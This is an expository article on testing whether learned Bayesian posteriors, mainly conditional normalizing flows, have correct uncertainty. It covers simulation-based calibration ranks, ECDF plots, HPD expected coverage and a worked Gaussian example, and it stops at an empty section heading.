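# Checking the Uncertainty of Learned Posterior Approximations, with Conditional Normalizing Flows as the Main Case

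## What a learned posterior is and what correct uncertainty means

Bayesian inference is a way of estimating unknown quantities from data, in which probability distributions express what an analyst knows before and after seeing the data. The *prior* p(θ) is the distribution over the unknown parameters θ before the data arrive. The *likelihood* p(x|θ) is the probability, or probability density, of the data x when the parameters have the value θ. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution of the parameters given the data:

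p(θ|x) = p(θ) p(x|θ) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(θ) p(x|θ) dθ.

The denominator p(x) does not depend on θ and only scales the result so that it integrates to one.

Analysts often report a posterior through *credible regions*. A 90% credible region is a set of parameter values that holds 90% of the posterior probability given the observed data. Many sets meet that condition, and the smallest is the highest posterior density (HPD) region. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) contrasts credible regions with frequentist confidence sets, which are guaranteed to contain a fixed true parameter in a stated fraction of repeated experiments. Tests of Bayesian computation also measure how often a set contains the true parameter over many repetitions, but they draw a new true parameter from the prior each time.

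The posterior can be computed exactly in a model with one parameter θ and one measurement x. The prior is θ ~ N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement is the parameter plus noise, x|θ ~ N(θ, 1). The posterior is then proportional to exp(−θ²/2 − (x−θ)²/2). Completing the square turns the exponent into −(θ − x/2)² plus a term without θ, so the true posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). Its mean is halfway between the prior mean and the measurement, and its standard deviation is 0.71 for every x. For x = 1.2, the central 90% credible interval runs from −0.56 to 1.76.

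### Learning a posterior from simulations

Most scientific models do not allow such a calculation. The standard method for these models is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples a posterior by a random walk that converges to it in the long run. MCMC usually evaluates the likelihood at every step, and it must be rerun for every dataset. For a stochastic simulator, the likelihood may be too difficult to compute. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (Wieland, Waßmuth and colleagues, 2026) studies epidemic models whose likelihood is an integral over every possible course of the unobserved infections. Simulating data from such a model is much easier. *Simulation-based inference* is Bayesian inference that needs only these simulations, without evaluating the likelihood.

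Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the idea with the example of a thrown ball. The unknown parameter is the throwing angle, the data are the distance reached, and the noise comes from tailwind and measurement error. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one but nothing in between, so the posterior has two peaks. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, could find this posterior by simulating many throws and keeping only those that land close to 13 metres. But it wastes most of the simulations. In an illustration by Dax and colleagues, only 30 of 2,000 come close enough to keep.

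*Neural posterior estimation* (NPE) uses all of them. It draws parameters θᵢ from the prior, runs the simulator once at each to obtain a dataset xᵢ, and fits a neural network q(θ|x), a distribution over θ that varies with x, by minimising the loss

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log q(θᵢ|xᵢ).

The loss is low when the network gives high density to the parameters that in fact produced each dataset. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, applied to simulated pairs. That it leads to the posterior follows from a short calculation, which Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, sets out. As N grows, L approaches the expected value of −log q(θ|x) over the joint distribution of parameters and data. Adding and subtracting log p(θ|x) inside that expectation gives

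E[−log q(θ|x)] = Eₓ[ KL( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ) ] + Eₓ[ H( p(·|x) ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean under p of log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. H is the entropy of the true posterior and does not depend on q. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the average divergence from p to q over datasets, and the minimum is at q = p.

Each simulated dataset comes with only one draw from its posterior, the θᵢ that generated it, and a single draw gives little information about a distribution. Dax and colleagues explain that having many datasets makes up for this, because the network interpolates between similar ones, provided the likelihood varies smoothly with the data.

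Because the loss includes the entropy term, its value alone doesn't show how good a trained network is. In the Gaussian example the entropy term is 1.072 (in natural-log units), so a loss of 1.130 means the average divergence is 0.058. In a real application the entropy term is unknown, and the loss can only rank networks trained on the same problem. The loss also weights each dataset by p(x), the frequency with which the simulator produces it, so unusual data have little influence on training even when they are the scientifically interesting ones.

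KL from p to q is infinite if q gives no probability to a region where p has some, so many authors call the loss mass-covering. It protects against overconfidence less than that term suggests. In the Gaussian example, a learned posterior whose standard deviation is 0.8 times the true one has a divergence of 0.058, and one that is too wide by the reciprocal factor of 1.25 has a divergence of 0.043. The divergence is somewhat larger for the posterior that is too narrow, but both are small.

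Once trained, the network can produce posterior draws for a new dataset without further fitting, in milliseconds according to Deistler and colleagues. Such inference is *amortized*, since simulation and training are done once and shared by later analyses. Researchers can choose how widely to share a network. Wieland and colleagues trained a separate network for each experiment, so that each one served any dataset with the same observation schedule. Sequential variants of NPE narrow the scope further by concentrating their simulations on one observed dataset. This saves simulations, but Thiele points out that it makes calibration tests impractical, because those tests require the network to handle data from the whole prior. The tests need posteriors for hundreds or thousands of simulated datasets, which would be prohibitive if each required its own fit. An amortized network can produce them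 with little computation, as *GenSBI* (2026), a paper on a software library, also stresses.

### Conditional normalizing flows

NPE needs a family of distributions that is flexible enough to resemble real posteriors, has a density that can be computed for the loss, and is fast to sample from. A conditional normalizing flow meets these needs with one invertible network.

A conditional normalizing flow starts with a base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian z ~ N(0, I) with as many dimensions as θ. A map T then turns z into parameters, θ = T(z; x). The map depends on the data x, and for every x it must be invertible and differentiable in z. Drawing z from the base distribution and applying the map gives a sample from the learned posterior at x.

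To obtain the density at a given θ, one runs the map backwards, z = T⁻¹(θ; x), and applies the change-of-variables formula

q(θ|x) = N(z; 0, I) · |det ∂T/∂z|⁻¹.

The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small volume around z. The probability inside the volume has to stay the same, so density falls where the map expands space and rises where it contracts it (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*).

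For the Gaussian example, the exact flow is T(z; x) = x/2 + 0.71z. Its derivative with respect to z is 0.71 everywhere, and the formula gives the density of N(x/2, 1/2). A flow that learned T(z; x) = x/2 + 0.57z instead would have the right centre for every dataset but only 0.8 times the right standard deviation, and its draws would still look reasonable.

Real posteriors need more complicated maps, which can be built by chaining simple ones. A chain of invertible maps is invertible, and its Jacobian determinant is the product of the determinants of the individual maps. One common choice for these maps is the *coupling layer*, which leaves part of the vector unchanged and transforms the rest with a simple invertible function. A neural network computes the coefficients of that function from the unchanged part and the data, so both the inverse and the determinant are easy to calculate. Training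 runs the chain from θ to z to evaluate the loss, and sampling runs it from z to θ. The inverse map can also be used to test the finished flow.

Papamakarios and colleagues prove that flows can in principle represent any distribution whose density is positive everywhere and whose conditional probabilities vary smoothly. They first apply to each coordinate of θ its cumulative distribution function given the preceding coordinates, which makes the distribution uniform on a cube. They then use inverse cumulative distribution functions to turn the uniform distribution into the Gaussian. This proves that a suitable map exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it.

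Data are often hard to feed to a flow directly, for example when they form a long time series or when the number of observations varies. A *summary network* h(x) first compresses them into a short vector, and the flow takes that vector as its condition, giving q(θ|h(x)). The two networks usually train together on the same loss. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a widely used software package, recommends that the summary vector have at least two to four times as many entries as there are parameters. The epidemic study of Wieland and colleagues used a recurrent summary network with 64 units, a flow with eight coupling layers, and 100,000 simulated epidemics for training.

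### Where the errors come from

In theory, q equals p at the minimum of the loss, but in practice training never quite reaches that minimum. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide the remaining divergence into an estimation error from finitely many simulations, an approximation error from the limits of the network, and an optimization error from imperfect training. They study a related kind of network that predicts new outcomes directly instead of parameters, but it trains on the same log loss and the decomposition also applies to NPE. For NPE, it helps to treat the summary network separately, since a poor summary has its own effect on the uncertainty.

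**Too few simulations.** Thiele considers limited simulation budgets the critical problem for astrophysics and cosmology, where a single run can require a great deal of computation. No general rule gives the number needed. Deistler and colleagues report that most successful applications used at least a few thousand simulations, and that the number did not correlate significantly with the number of parameters in the 106 published applications they collected. A shortage can cause overconfidence. Each training dataset xᵢ occurs with only one θᵢ, so a network that memorises its training set shrinks its posterior at xᵢ towards that single point, as Dax and colleagues describe. This overfitting shows up in the loss on held-out simulations. Where the simulator is fast, generating new pairs for every training step avoids it.

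Flows must be invertible, which restricts their architecture and limits their flexibility. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that coupling flows may do poorly with many dimensions or several modes. Several modes are difficult because a continuous map cannot split a Gaussian into separate pieces, so a flow of finite size tends to leave a thin bridge of probability between peaks that should be separate. Diffusion models and flow matching, which generate samples in many small steps, are less restricted but slower, especially at evaluating a density. Ordinary flows are still widely used for posteriors with few parameters and a simple shape, which Thiele considers typical of cosmology.

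**Information lost in the summary.** Suppose the Gaussian example had ten independent measurements instead of one. The true posterior would have variance 1/11, and the average of the ten would carry all the information about θ. If the summary network passed on only the first measurement, the best possible flow would return N(x₁/2, 1/2), with a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of the true posterior's 0.30. Because this is the exact posterior given x₁ alone, its credible intervals would contain the true parameter exactly as often as they should, but they would be more than twice as wide as necessary.

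**Imperfect training.** Gradient descent on a large network may not find the best weights. Theorems about what networks can represent do not help to choose a network's size in advance, and *Amortized Bayesian inference for actigraph time sheet data from mobile devices* (2026) notes that the size must still be found by experiment. Hülskamp and colleagues compared their carefully trained networks with long MCMC runs, using 24 chains for each task, and found a small gap that was largest for dataset sizes rare in training. Networks that differed only in random seed and training data also gave different posteriors, and more data or larger models did not fully remove the differences. Comparing several trained networks therefore reveals part of the error, but not any error they share.

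All of this assumes that the simulator could have produced the data. Real data that violate this assumption raise a further problem that better training on the same simulations does not fix.

### Three standards for correct uncertainty

"Accurate" and "reliable" may each refer to any of three standards for a learned posterior, and a network can meet one standard but fail another.

*Calibration* is the weakest sense in which uncertainty can be correct. To check it, we draw a parameter from the prior, simulate a dataset from that parameter, compute the learned posterior's 90% credible region, and record whether the region contains the parameter. The long-run fraction of regions that do is the *expected coverage* at the 90% level. A learned posterior is calibrated if its expected coverage matches the stated level at all levels. It is *overconfident* if its regions contain the true parameter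 less often than stated, and *conservative* if they contain it at least as often as stated.

The exact posterior is calibrated because, once the simulated dataset is fixed, the parameter that generated it and a fresh draw from the exact posterior have the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) start from this fact in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. A region with 90% of the posterior probability must therefore contain the generating parameter 90% of the time.

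The narrow flow in the Gaussian example has a standard deviation 0.8 times the true one. A 90% Gaussian interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the centre, so the flow's interval reaches only 1.645 × 0.8 = 1.316 true standard deviations. A Gaussian holds about 81% of its probability within that distance, so the flow's 90% intervals miss the truth about 19% of the time instead of 10%.

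*Correctness at one dataset* means that q(θ|x) equals p(θ|x) for the particular x the scientist observed. This is usually what the scientist wants, but calibration does not guarantee it, because errors at different datasets can cancel in the average. In the extreme case, a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior is perfectly calibrated. In the Gaussian example, its 90% interval is always −1.645 to 1.645, which contains 98% of the true posterior probability when x = 0 and 58% when x = 3.

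*Closeness to the true posterior* is a matter of degree, and quantifying it requires a measure of distance between distributions, such as the KL divergence, which one can evaluate at a single dataset or average over many. Different measures can rank networks differently, and Dax and colleagues see no universally right choice of metric or way to combine results across datasets. A network that is excellent on most data and poor on some may be better or worse than one that is mediocre on all of it, depending on its use.

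The Gaussian example shows how far the standards can diverge. The table compares the exact posterior with the narrow one and with the prior.

| Learned posterior | Average KL from the true posterior | 90% intervals: expected coverage | True probability held at x = 0 | True probability held at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, N(x/2, 0.50) | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Too narrow, N(x/2, 0.32) | 0.058 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
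| Prior, N(0, 1) | 0.347 | 90% | 98% | 58% |

The narrow posterior fails a calibration test that the prior passes, even though its average divergence from the true posterior is one sixth of the prior's and it would be far more useful for most scientific purposes.

If the average divergence is zero, the learned posterior is correct at essentially every dataset and is therefore calibrated. A small divergence also limits the error in coverage. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that p and q give to any region differ by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.058 at some dataset therefore guarantees that a nominal 90% region there holds at least 73% of the true probability, whatever the shape of the error. In the Gaussian case, it holds 81%. Calibration does not guarantee that the divergence is small.

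Measuring closeness, however, requires the true posterior or a trusted substitute for it, and in many applications neither is available. Testing calibration requires only simulated pairs of parameters and data, because the parameter that generated each dataset is known.

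## The view that true parameters should rank uniformly among posterior draws

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) checks where the true parameter ranks among draws from the learned posterior, over many simulated datasets. Thiele explains it as a game in which a player tries to pick out the true parameter hidden among these draws. If the learned posterior is exact, no strategy beats chance. Any strategy amounts to sorting the values in some way and always picking the same position, so a tester can sort them and look for positions where the true parameter appears more often than chance.

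Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, gave the test its name and current form. One of them argued for it more bluntly in a blog post, *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018). According to the post, convergence diagnostics can show that a Markov chain has settled, but not that it has settled on the right distribution. Agreement with a long run of another algorithm shows at most that a method works on one dataset. SBC covers the whole range of data that the model can produce, and it can check any method that returns draws. But it checks only whether, for a given model, the posteriors of single quantities are right on average over simulated data.

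The post's author also dismissed the common practice of simulating data from one known parameter value and checking whether the method recovers it. A reader objected that this catches bugs, and the author conceded that it can reveal structural faults. It is still a poor test of uncertainty, as a case adapted from Talts and colleagues shows. In the Gaussian example, suppose the true parameter is 0 and the measurement is 2.4. The exact posterior's 90% interval runs from 0.04 to 2.36, which excludes the true value. A faulty program that set both the prior variance and the noise variance to 10 would return an interval from −2.5 to 4.9, which includes it.

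SBC draws a new true parameter from the prior for every dataset because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes, Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. If every dataset came from the same true parameter, even the exact posterior could appear miscalibrated. Its 90% intervals contain the true parameter 98% of the time if that parameter is always 0, and 63% of the time if it is always 2.

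### Why the ranks are uniform

Draw a true parameter θ* from the prior, simulate a dataset x from it, and then draw θ from the exact posterior at x. The joint density of the three is p(θ*) p(x|θ*) p(θ|x). By Bayes' theorem, the first two factors equal p(x) p(θ*|x), so

p(θ*, x, θ) = p(x) p(θ*|x) p(θ|x).

Swapping θ* and θ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Given x, the true parameter and the posterior draw are independent draws from the same distribution. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the user's guide to the MCMC package Stan, therefore describes Bayesian inference as "calibrated by construction" when the model generated the data.

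Talts and colleagues start from a different identity, that the average of the exact posteriors over simulated datasets equals the prior. Modrák and colleagues point out that SBC does not rest on this property, and that checks based on it detect different errors. In the Gaussian example, a flow that learned the wrong sign would return N(−x/2, 1/2). Its average over datasets is N(0, 1), exactly the prior, so a check based on the identity would miss the error. But its 90% intervals contain the true parameter only 54% of the time, so SBC would detect the error quickly.

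Now we take M independent draws from the exact posterior instead of one. Given x, the true parameter and the M draws are M + 1 independent values from the same distribution. When we sort them, the true parameter is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 positions, so its rank, the number of draws below it, is uniform on the integers from 0 to M.

Talts and colleagues prove the same result by integration. Let u be the share of the exact posterior that lies below the true value. Given u, the number of draws below it follows a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability u. Since u is itself uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of rank r is

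∫₀¹ C(M, r) uʳ (1 − u)ᴹ⁻ʳ du = 1/(M + 1),

where C(M, r) is the binomial coefficient. The result is exact for any M, however small.

The test then takes four steps:

1. Draw a true parameter from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Draw M independent values from the learned posterior for that dataset.
3. Compute a test quantity, such as the value of one parameter, for the true parameter and for each draw, and count the draws that fall below the truth. If there are ties, choose the rank at random among the tied positions.
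4. Repeat this for S datasets and compare the S ranks with a uniform distribution.

The same set of ranks also gives the coverage of intervals at many levels. With M = 99 posterior draws, there are 100 possible ranks, from 0 to 99, and the central 90% interval contains the true value when its rank is between 5 and 94, inclusive.

A correct posterior produces uniform ranks, but so do some wrong ones. For example, using the prior as the posterior gives uniform ranks when the test quantities are single parameters. Modrák and colleagues show that test quantities that depend on the data can reveal such errors.

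### From quantiles to ranks

The idea began as a way to find bugs in MCMC programs. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, compared a short program that simulates parameters and data with the longer one that fits the model. For each simulated dataset, they computed the fraction of posterior draws below the true parameter, which estimates its posterior quantile. They converted each quantile to a z-score with the inverse normal distribution function and summed the squares. If the software is correct, the sum should follow a χ² distribution.

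They tried this on a hierarchical model with six groups, using 20 simulated datasets and 5,000 draws for each. The correct program passed. They then introduced a bug that used the total sample size instead of the size of one group, and every statistic became extreme. Another bug replaced a prior variance of 25 with 5. Only the statistics for the affected parameter and a ratio that contained it were extreme, which showed where to look for the mistake.

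Their theorem, however, holds only as the number of draws goes to infinity. With M draws, the estimated quantile can take only M + 1 values, including 0 and 1, whose z-scores are infinite. Even a perfect program can produce these two values. In the 2006 experiment, the chance was only about 0.8% per parameter, but with 100 draws for each of 1,000 datasets, about 20 infinite z-scores would be normal.

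Stan's developers ran into the problem when the method gave bad results on models they knew worked. In *Cook et al spike at 0*, a discussion on Stan's forum, they compared the method's histograms with truly uniform numbers and found the two too easy to tell apart. Gelman published a correction in 2017. Talts and colleagues credit him with recognising there that correlated MCMC draws distort the distributions that the 2006 test assumed. In *Those correction notices, in full* (2024), Gelman wrote that a fully worked example with code might have revealed the error.

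Talts and colleagues removed the discreteness problem by using the rank itself, and they thinned the Markov chains to reduce the correlation between draws. On a linear regression that Stan fits very accurately, the 2006 procedure produced a strongly uneven histogram, while the new one revealed no problem.

### Reading the plots

The simplest display of the ranks is a histogram, whose shape shows how the learned posterior is wrong on average. If the posterior is too narrow, for example, the true parameter often falls above or below most of the draws, so the ranks cluster at both ends.

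An alternative is to plot the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of the ranks. We divide the ranks by M and plot, for each z between 0 and 1, the share of scaled ranks at or below z. If the ranks are uniform, the curve follows the diagonal closely, so deviations are easier to see after we subtract the diagonal. The resulting *ECDF difference plot* should then stay near zero.

| Error in the learned posterior | Rank histogram | ECDF difference plot |
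|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | ∪-shaped | Above zero on the left, below zero on the right |
| Too wide | ∩-shaped | Below zero on the left, above zero on the right |
| Shifted to values that are too low | Rises to the right | ∪-shaped, below zero |
| Shifted to values that are too high | Falls to the right | ∩-shaped, above zero |

A ∪ shape in a rank histogram means that the posterior is overconfident, but in an ECDF difference plot it means that the posterior is shifted downward. Correlated draws can also produce spikes at the lowest and highest ranks, even when the posterior is correct.

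In the Gaussian example, the narrow flow's standard deviation is 0.8 times the true one, so the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain 15% of the true parameters instead of 10%, and the two middle tenths contain 8% each. With 1,000 datasets, each outer bin would contain about 153 ranks where 100 are expected, give or take 9, and the ∪ shape in the histogram would be obvious. With 100 datasets, each would contain about 15 where 10 are expected, give or take 3, which could easily be chance.

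Histograms also depend on the choice of bins. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) shows a sample of 250 values that stays within the 95% limits with 20 bins but exceeds them with 50. The ECDF needs no bins, but it still needs limits. If the ranks are uniform, the number of ranks at or below a single point z follows a binomial distribution with S trials and probability z, which gives a 95% interval at z. But the ECDF is compared with such intervals at many points, so even with uniform ranks it will leave at least one of them far more than 5% of the time.

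Säilynoja and colleagues therefore widen the intervals until 95% of curves from uniform ranks stay inside along their whole length. They find the width by simulating many uniform samples and recording how extreme each curve is at its most extreme point. They also give a faster method that directly computes the probability that a curve stays inside, working from left to right. For 250 ranks, it took 0.6 seconds on a 2015 laptop, compared with 10 seconds for simulation. The older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal, and it is relatively insensitive in the tails, where an overconfident posterior's excess of extreme ranks is easiest to distinguish from noise.

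In one of their examples, the true values have 1.25 times the standard deviation of the draws, which is the same error as the narrow flow has. With 250 values, some bin counts in a 50-bin histogram fell outside their limits, but the ECDF difference plot showed the pattern more clearly.

The ECDF was also more sensitive than the histogram when Talts and colleagues used INLA, a fast approximation, to fit a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, every bar of the histogram lay within its limits, but the ECDF showed a slight excess of low ranks. They still considered INLA a good approximation for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but thought the error made it unsuitable for a country such as Australia, where prevalence was 0.1%.

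### How many simulated datasets are needed

The precision of the test depends mainly on the number of simulated datasets. If the true coverage of an interval is 90%, the coverage measured on S datasets has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/S), which is 0.03 for 100 datasets and about 0.01 for 1,000.

With 100 datasets, the narrow flow's expected coverage of 81% is three standard errors below 90%. A calibrated posterior would have measured coverage of 81% or less only about once in 200 tries. But the narrow flow's measured coverage also varies, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the tester rejects any coverage below 84%, the flow will pass about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 datasets and a limit two standard errors below 90%, it would almost never pass.

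Detecting smaller errors takes more datasets. If a flow's standard deviation is 0.95 times the true one, its 90% intervals contain the true parameter 88% of the time. This shortfall is just under two standard errors with 1,000 datasets and about six with 10,000.

Summaries also differ in sensitivity. Coverage of the central interval adds up the misses on both sides, so it is good at detecting a posterior that is too narrow. It is much worse at detecting a small shift, because a shift adds misses on one side and removes them on the other. The ECDF band can detect errors of any shape, but it needs a larger deviation at any one point. With only 100 datasets, the narrow flow's curve would often stay inside the band even though its coverage looked suspicious.

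Talts and colleagues used 100 posterior draws per dataset in all their experiments, with 10,000 datasets for the models that took less computation and 1,000 for the Kenyan model. For histograms they recommend about 20 datasets per bin, so 20 bins require 400 datasets and 100 datasets support only five bins, though even a few datasets can reveal gross errors. More draws make the ranks finer but do not replace additional datasets. Talts and colleagues also suggest choosing the number of draws, M, so that M + 1 is divisible by a large power of two, such as 1,023 draws instead of 1,000, because the ranks then divide evenly into bins.

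No trained network is exact, so a strict test of uniformity will reject nearly all of them once the number of datasets, S, is large enough. A rejection with 10,000 datasets may reflect an error too small to matter. Modrák and colleagues generally prefer plots to numerical tests, partly because plots discourage a simple pass-or-fail verdict. For a learned posterior, reporting the measured coverage with its standard error is more useful than reporting the test's p-value alone.

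### Many parameters

SBC produces a separate set of ranks for each test quantity, so a model with 20 parameters gives 20 plots. If the tester checks each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, a perfect posterior has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The bands of Säilynoja and colleagues account for the many points along one curve but not for the number of parameters.

A Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 parameters, each plot would get a 99.75% band instead of a 95% one. The correction keeps false alarms rare but makes each test less sensitive. Cook and colleagues reduced this loss of sensitivity by grouping related parameters, such as the means of all groups in a hierarchical model, and formally testing only the average of each group. This works well when one piece of code handles the whole group, since a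 bug there would usually affect every parameter in it. A flow can be wrong about some parameters in a group and right about others, and errors of opposite sign could cancel in the average, so it is safer to keep a flow's individual plots and widen their bands.

Uniform ranks for each parameter separately also do not show that the joint distribution is right. Deistler and colleagues note that a learned posterior can pass with the wrong correlations between parameters. Testers can look for such errors by also ranking combinations of parameters, such as the ratios and products Cook and colleagues suggested, but they then have more tests to correct for.

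### The cost for flows and for MCMC

An amortized flow can produce 1,000 learned posteriors in seconds. Its draws are independent, as the rank argument requires, so a spike at the end ranks cannot come from correlation between draws and must come from chance or an error in the learned posterior.

Simulating the test datasets takes the most computation in this check. These datasets must be separate from the training data, because reusing training data could hide overfitting. Deistler and colleagues warn that the extra simulations can take up a significant part of the total computation. When each simulation takes a lot of computation, the analyst has to choose between training a better network and measuring its errors more precisely.

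If one MCMC run takes ten minutes, the 1,000 runs for a test take about a week on a single processor. The runs can be done in parallel, and Talts and colleagues completed each of their experiments within a few hours on computing clusters. Successive MCMC draws are also correlated, so the tester has to thin the chain by keeping only draws that are far enough apart. With a chain of 4,000 draws and an effective sample size of 100, the tester would keep every 40th draw. If the effective sample size is below the required M, the chain must run longer. For one hierarchical model whose chains mixed very poorly, Talts and colleagues found it impractical to obtain even 100 effective draws per dataset. They ran the test without thinning, and the bias was large enough to show anyway.

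SBC also detects slightly different errors in a flow than in MCMC. With MCMC, the simulator and the fitting program implement the model separately, so SBC can reveal a mistake in either. NPE uses one simulator to generate both the training data and the test data. A clear failure therefore suggests a problem with the network or its training. A bug in the simulator affects both sets equally and leaves the ranks uniform.

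Deistler and colleagues applied SBC to a flow for a simplified gravitational-wave problem, in which the masses of two merging black holes are inferred from a pair of detector signals with 8,192 time points each. They used 75,000 simulations, a convolutional summary network and a spline flow, which builds its invertible map from smooth curves joined end to end. The ranks of both masses were consistent with uniformity. Because this checked each mass separately, they also tested credible regions for the two masses together, and these were calibrated as well.

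## The view that credible regions should never be too small

A rank test rejects a posterior that is too wide just as readily as one that is too narrow. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, argue that for science, being too narrow is the worse error. They follow Karl Popper's view that observations can refute a theory but never verify it, which implies that physicists use data mainly to exclude parameter values. A credible region that is too small excludes values that may be true and can mislead later research, while one that is too large only keeps some values that the data could have ruled out. They conclude that a learned posterior should err on the wide side, however few simulations were available to train it.

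Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, use dark matter as an example. In many models one parameter, the thermal relic mass, separates warm dark matter from cold. An overconfident posterior that favours high masses could wrongly exclude the sterile neutrino, a much-studied candidate for warm dark matter.

### What a distance leaves out

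Hermans and colleagues illustrate their argument with a figure of two approximations to the same posterior, one overconfident and one conservative. For each, they train a classifier to tell its draws from draws of the true posterior. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random draw from one distribution above a random draw from the other. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two distributions apart, and 1 means they do not overlap. Both approximations score 0.7, although only the overconfident one would lead a scientist to exclude plausible values.

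The Gaussian example behaves the same way. If the learned posterior has the right centre but is too wide or too narrow by a factor of 1.96, the best possible classifier scores 0.7. The narrow posterior's 90% intervals contain the true parameter 60% of the time, and the wide posterior's contain it 99.9% of the time.

The KL divergence that NPE minimises is larger for the narrow posterior (0.75) than for the wide one (0.30), but a single value does not show whether a posterior is too narrow or too wide. Hermans and colleagues add that every approximation differs somewhat from the true posterior, and that there is no rule for how large a difference is acceptable. They want coverage reported alongside a distance.

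### Expected coverage of HPD regions

The HPD region of a learned posterior q(θ|x) at level 1 − α is the set of parameter values whose density is at least t(x), where the threshold t(x) is chosen so that the set contains 1 − α of the learned posterior's probability. Its expected coverage is how often it contains the true parameter over many simulated datasets.

Hermans and colleagues found the threshold by evaluating the density on a grid of parameter values. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and their problems had at most three. A flow needs no grid, because it can both produce draws and compute their density. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, describe the usual algorithm:

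1. Draw a true parameter θ* from the prior and simulate a dataset x from it.
2. Draw M values from the flow at x and compute the flow's density at each.
3. Compute the flow's density at θ*.
4. Find the share of draws whose density is higher than the density at θ*. If this share is below 90%, the 90% HPD region contains θ*.
5. Repeat for many datasets. The fraction of datasets whose region contains θ* estimates the expected coverage.

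One set of shares gives the coverage at every level, and testers usually plot this coverage against the stated level. The curve for a calibrated posterior follows the diagonal, the curve for a conservative one stays on or above it, and the curve for an overconfident one falls below it.

The procedure is SBC with the learned density as the test quantity, so the number of datasets limits its precision in the same way. It improves on ranking each parameter separately because it tests all parameters together. Suppose a true posterior over two parameters is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and a flow learns the right mean and variance for each parameter but no correlation. The separate ranks would be uniform, but the flow's 90% HPD regions would contain the true parameters 88% of the time, and its 50% regions 59% of the time. The flow is overconfident at the 90% level and conservative at the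 50% level, which is a reason to look at the whole curve.

The algorithm needs a density, which some generative models do not readily provide. For those models, a test called TARP instead ranks draws by their distance from a random reference point.

### The 2021 study

Hermans and colleagues measured expected coverage on seven simulators. One, SLCP, was an artificial problem with a simple likelihood and a complex posterior. The others modelled particle collisions, a queue, predators and prey, an epidemic on a grid, a stream of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from merging black holes. A thousand simulations took 0.2 seconds for the simplest problems and about 11 hours for the stellar stream.

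They compared two amortized methods with five that fit one dataset at a time. The amortized methods were NPE with flows and *neural ratio estimation* (NRE), which trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones and derives the posterior from the classifier's output. The other five were two forms of approximate Bayesian computation and three sequential neural methods. The simulation budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072.

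Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations and with the non-amortized methods, including the sequential ones, which are designed to save simulations. Running more simulations did not guarantee conservative regions. Hermans and colleagues suggest that in sequential methods, an early posterior that is too narrow keeps later simulations away from the region it wrongly excluded, so the error reinforces itself.

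The evidence is stronger for the amortized methods because the team tested each network on at least 5,000 datasets. The other methods require repeating the whole inference for each dataset, so the team tested them on only 300, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points at the 90% level. Even these smaller tests took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 days for an amortized one, and were not feasible for the two astronomy problems. Testing a non-amortized method also assesses only the training procedure, because the posterior for the scientist's own data comes from a new, untested fit.

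In the thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) revisits the study and points out that it predates diffusion models in this field and newer sequential methods that do allow coverage tests over a limited range of data. The study therefore doesn't show which method is best today. But it did change practice, and Delaunoy notes that many applied papers now report expected coverage.

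As a simple remedy, the study also trained five networks independently and averaged their densities. Such ensembles consistently had higher coverage than their average member, although some were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations helped less reliably, perhaps because each resample contains fewer distinct simulations.

The Gaussian example shows why averaging helps. Suppose each network's posterior has 0.8 times the true standard deviation, and its centre is off by a random error of typically 0.6 true standard deviations. One network's 90% intervals then contain the true parameter 74% of the time. Averaging five networks raises this to about 87%, because the errors in the centres partly cancel and the disagreement between networks widens the result. If all five networks made the same error, averaging would change nothing. Averaging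 also cannot make the NPE loss worse than the members' average loss, since the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The drawback is having to train and run five networks.

### Training for wider posteriors

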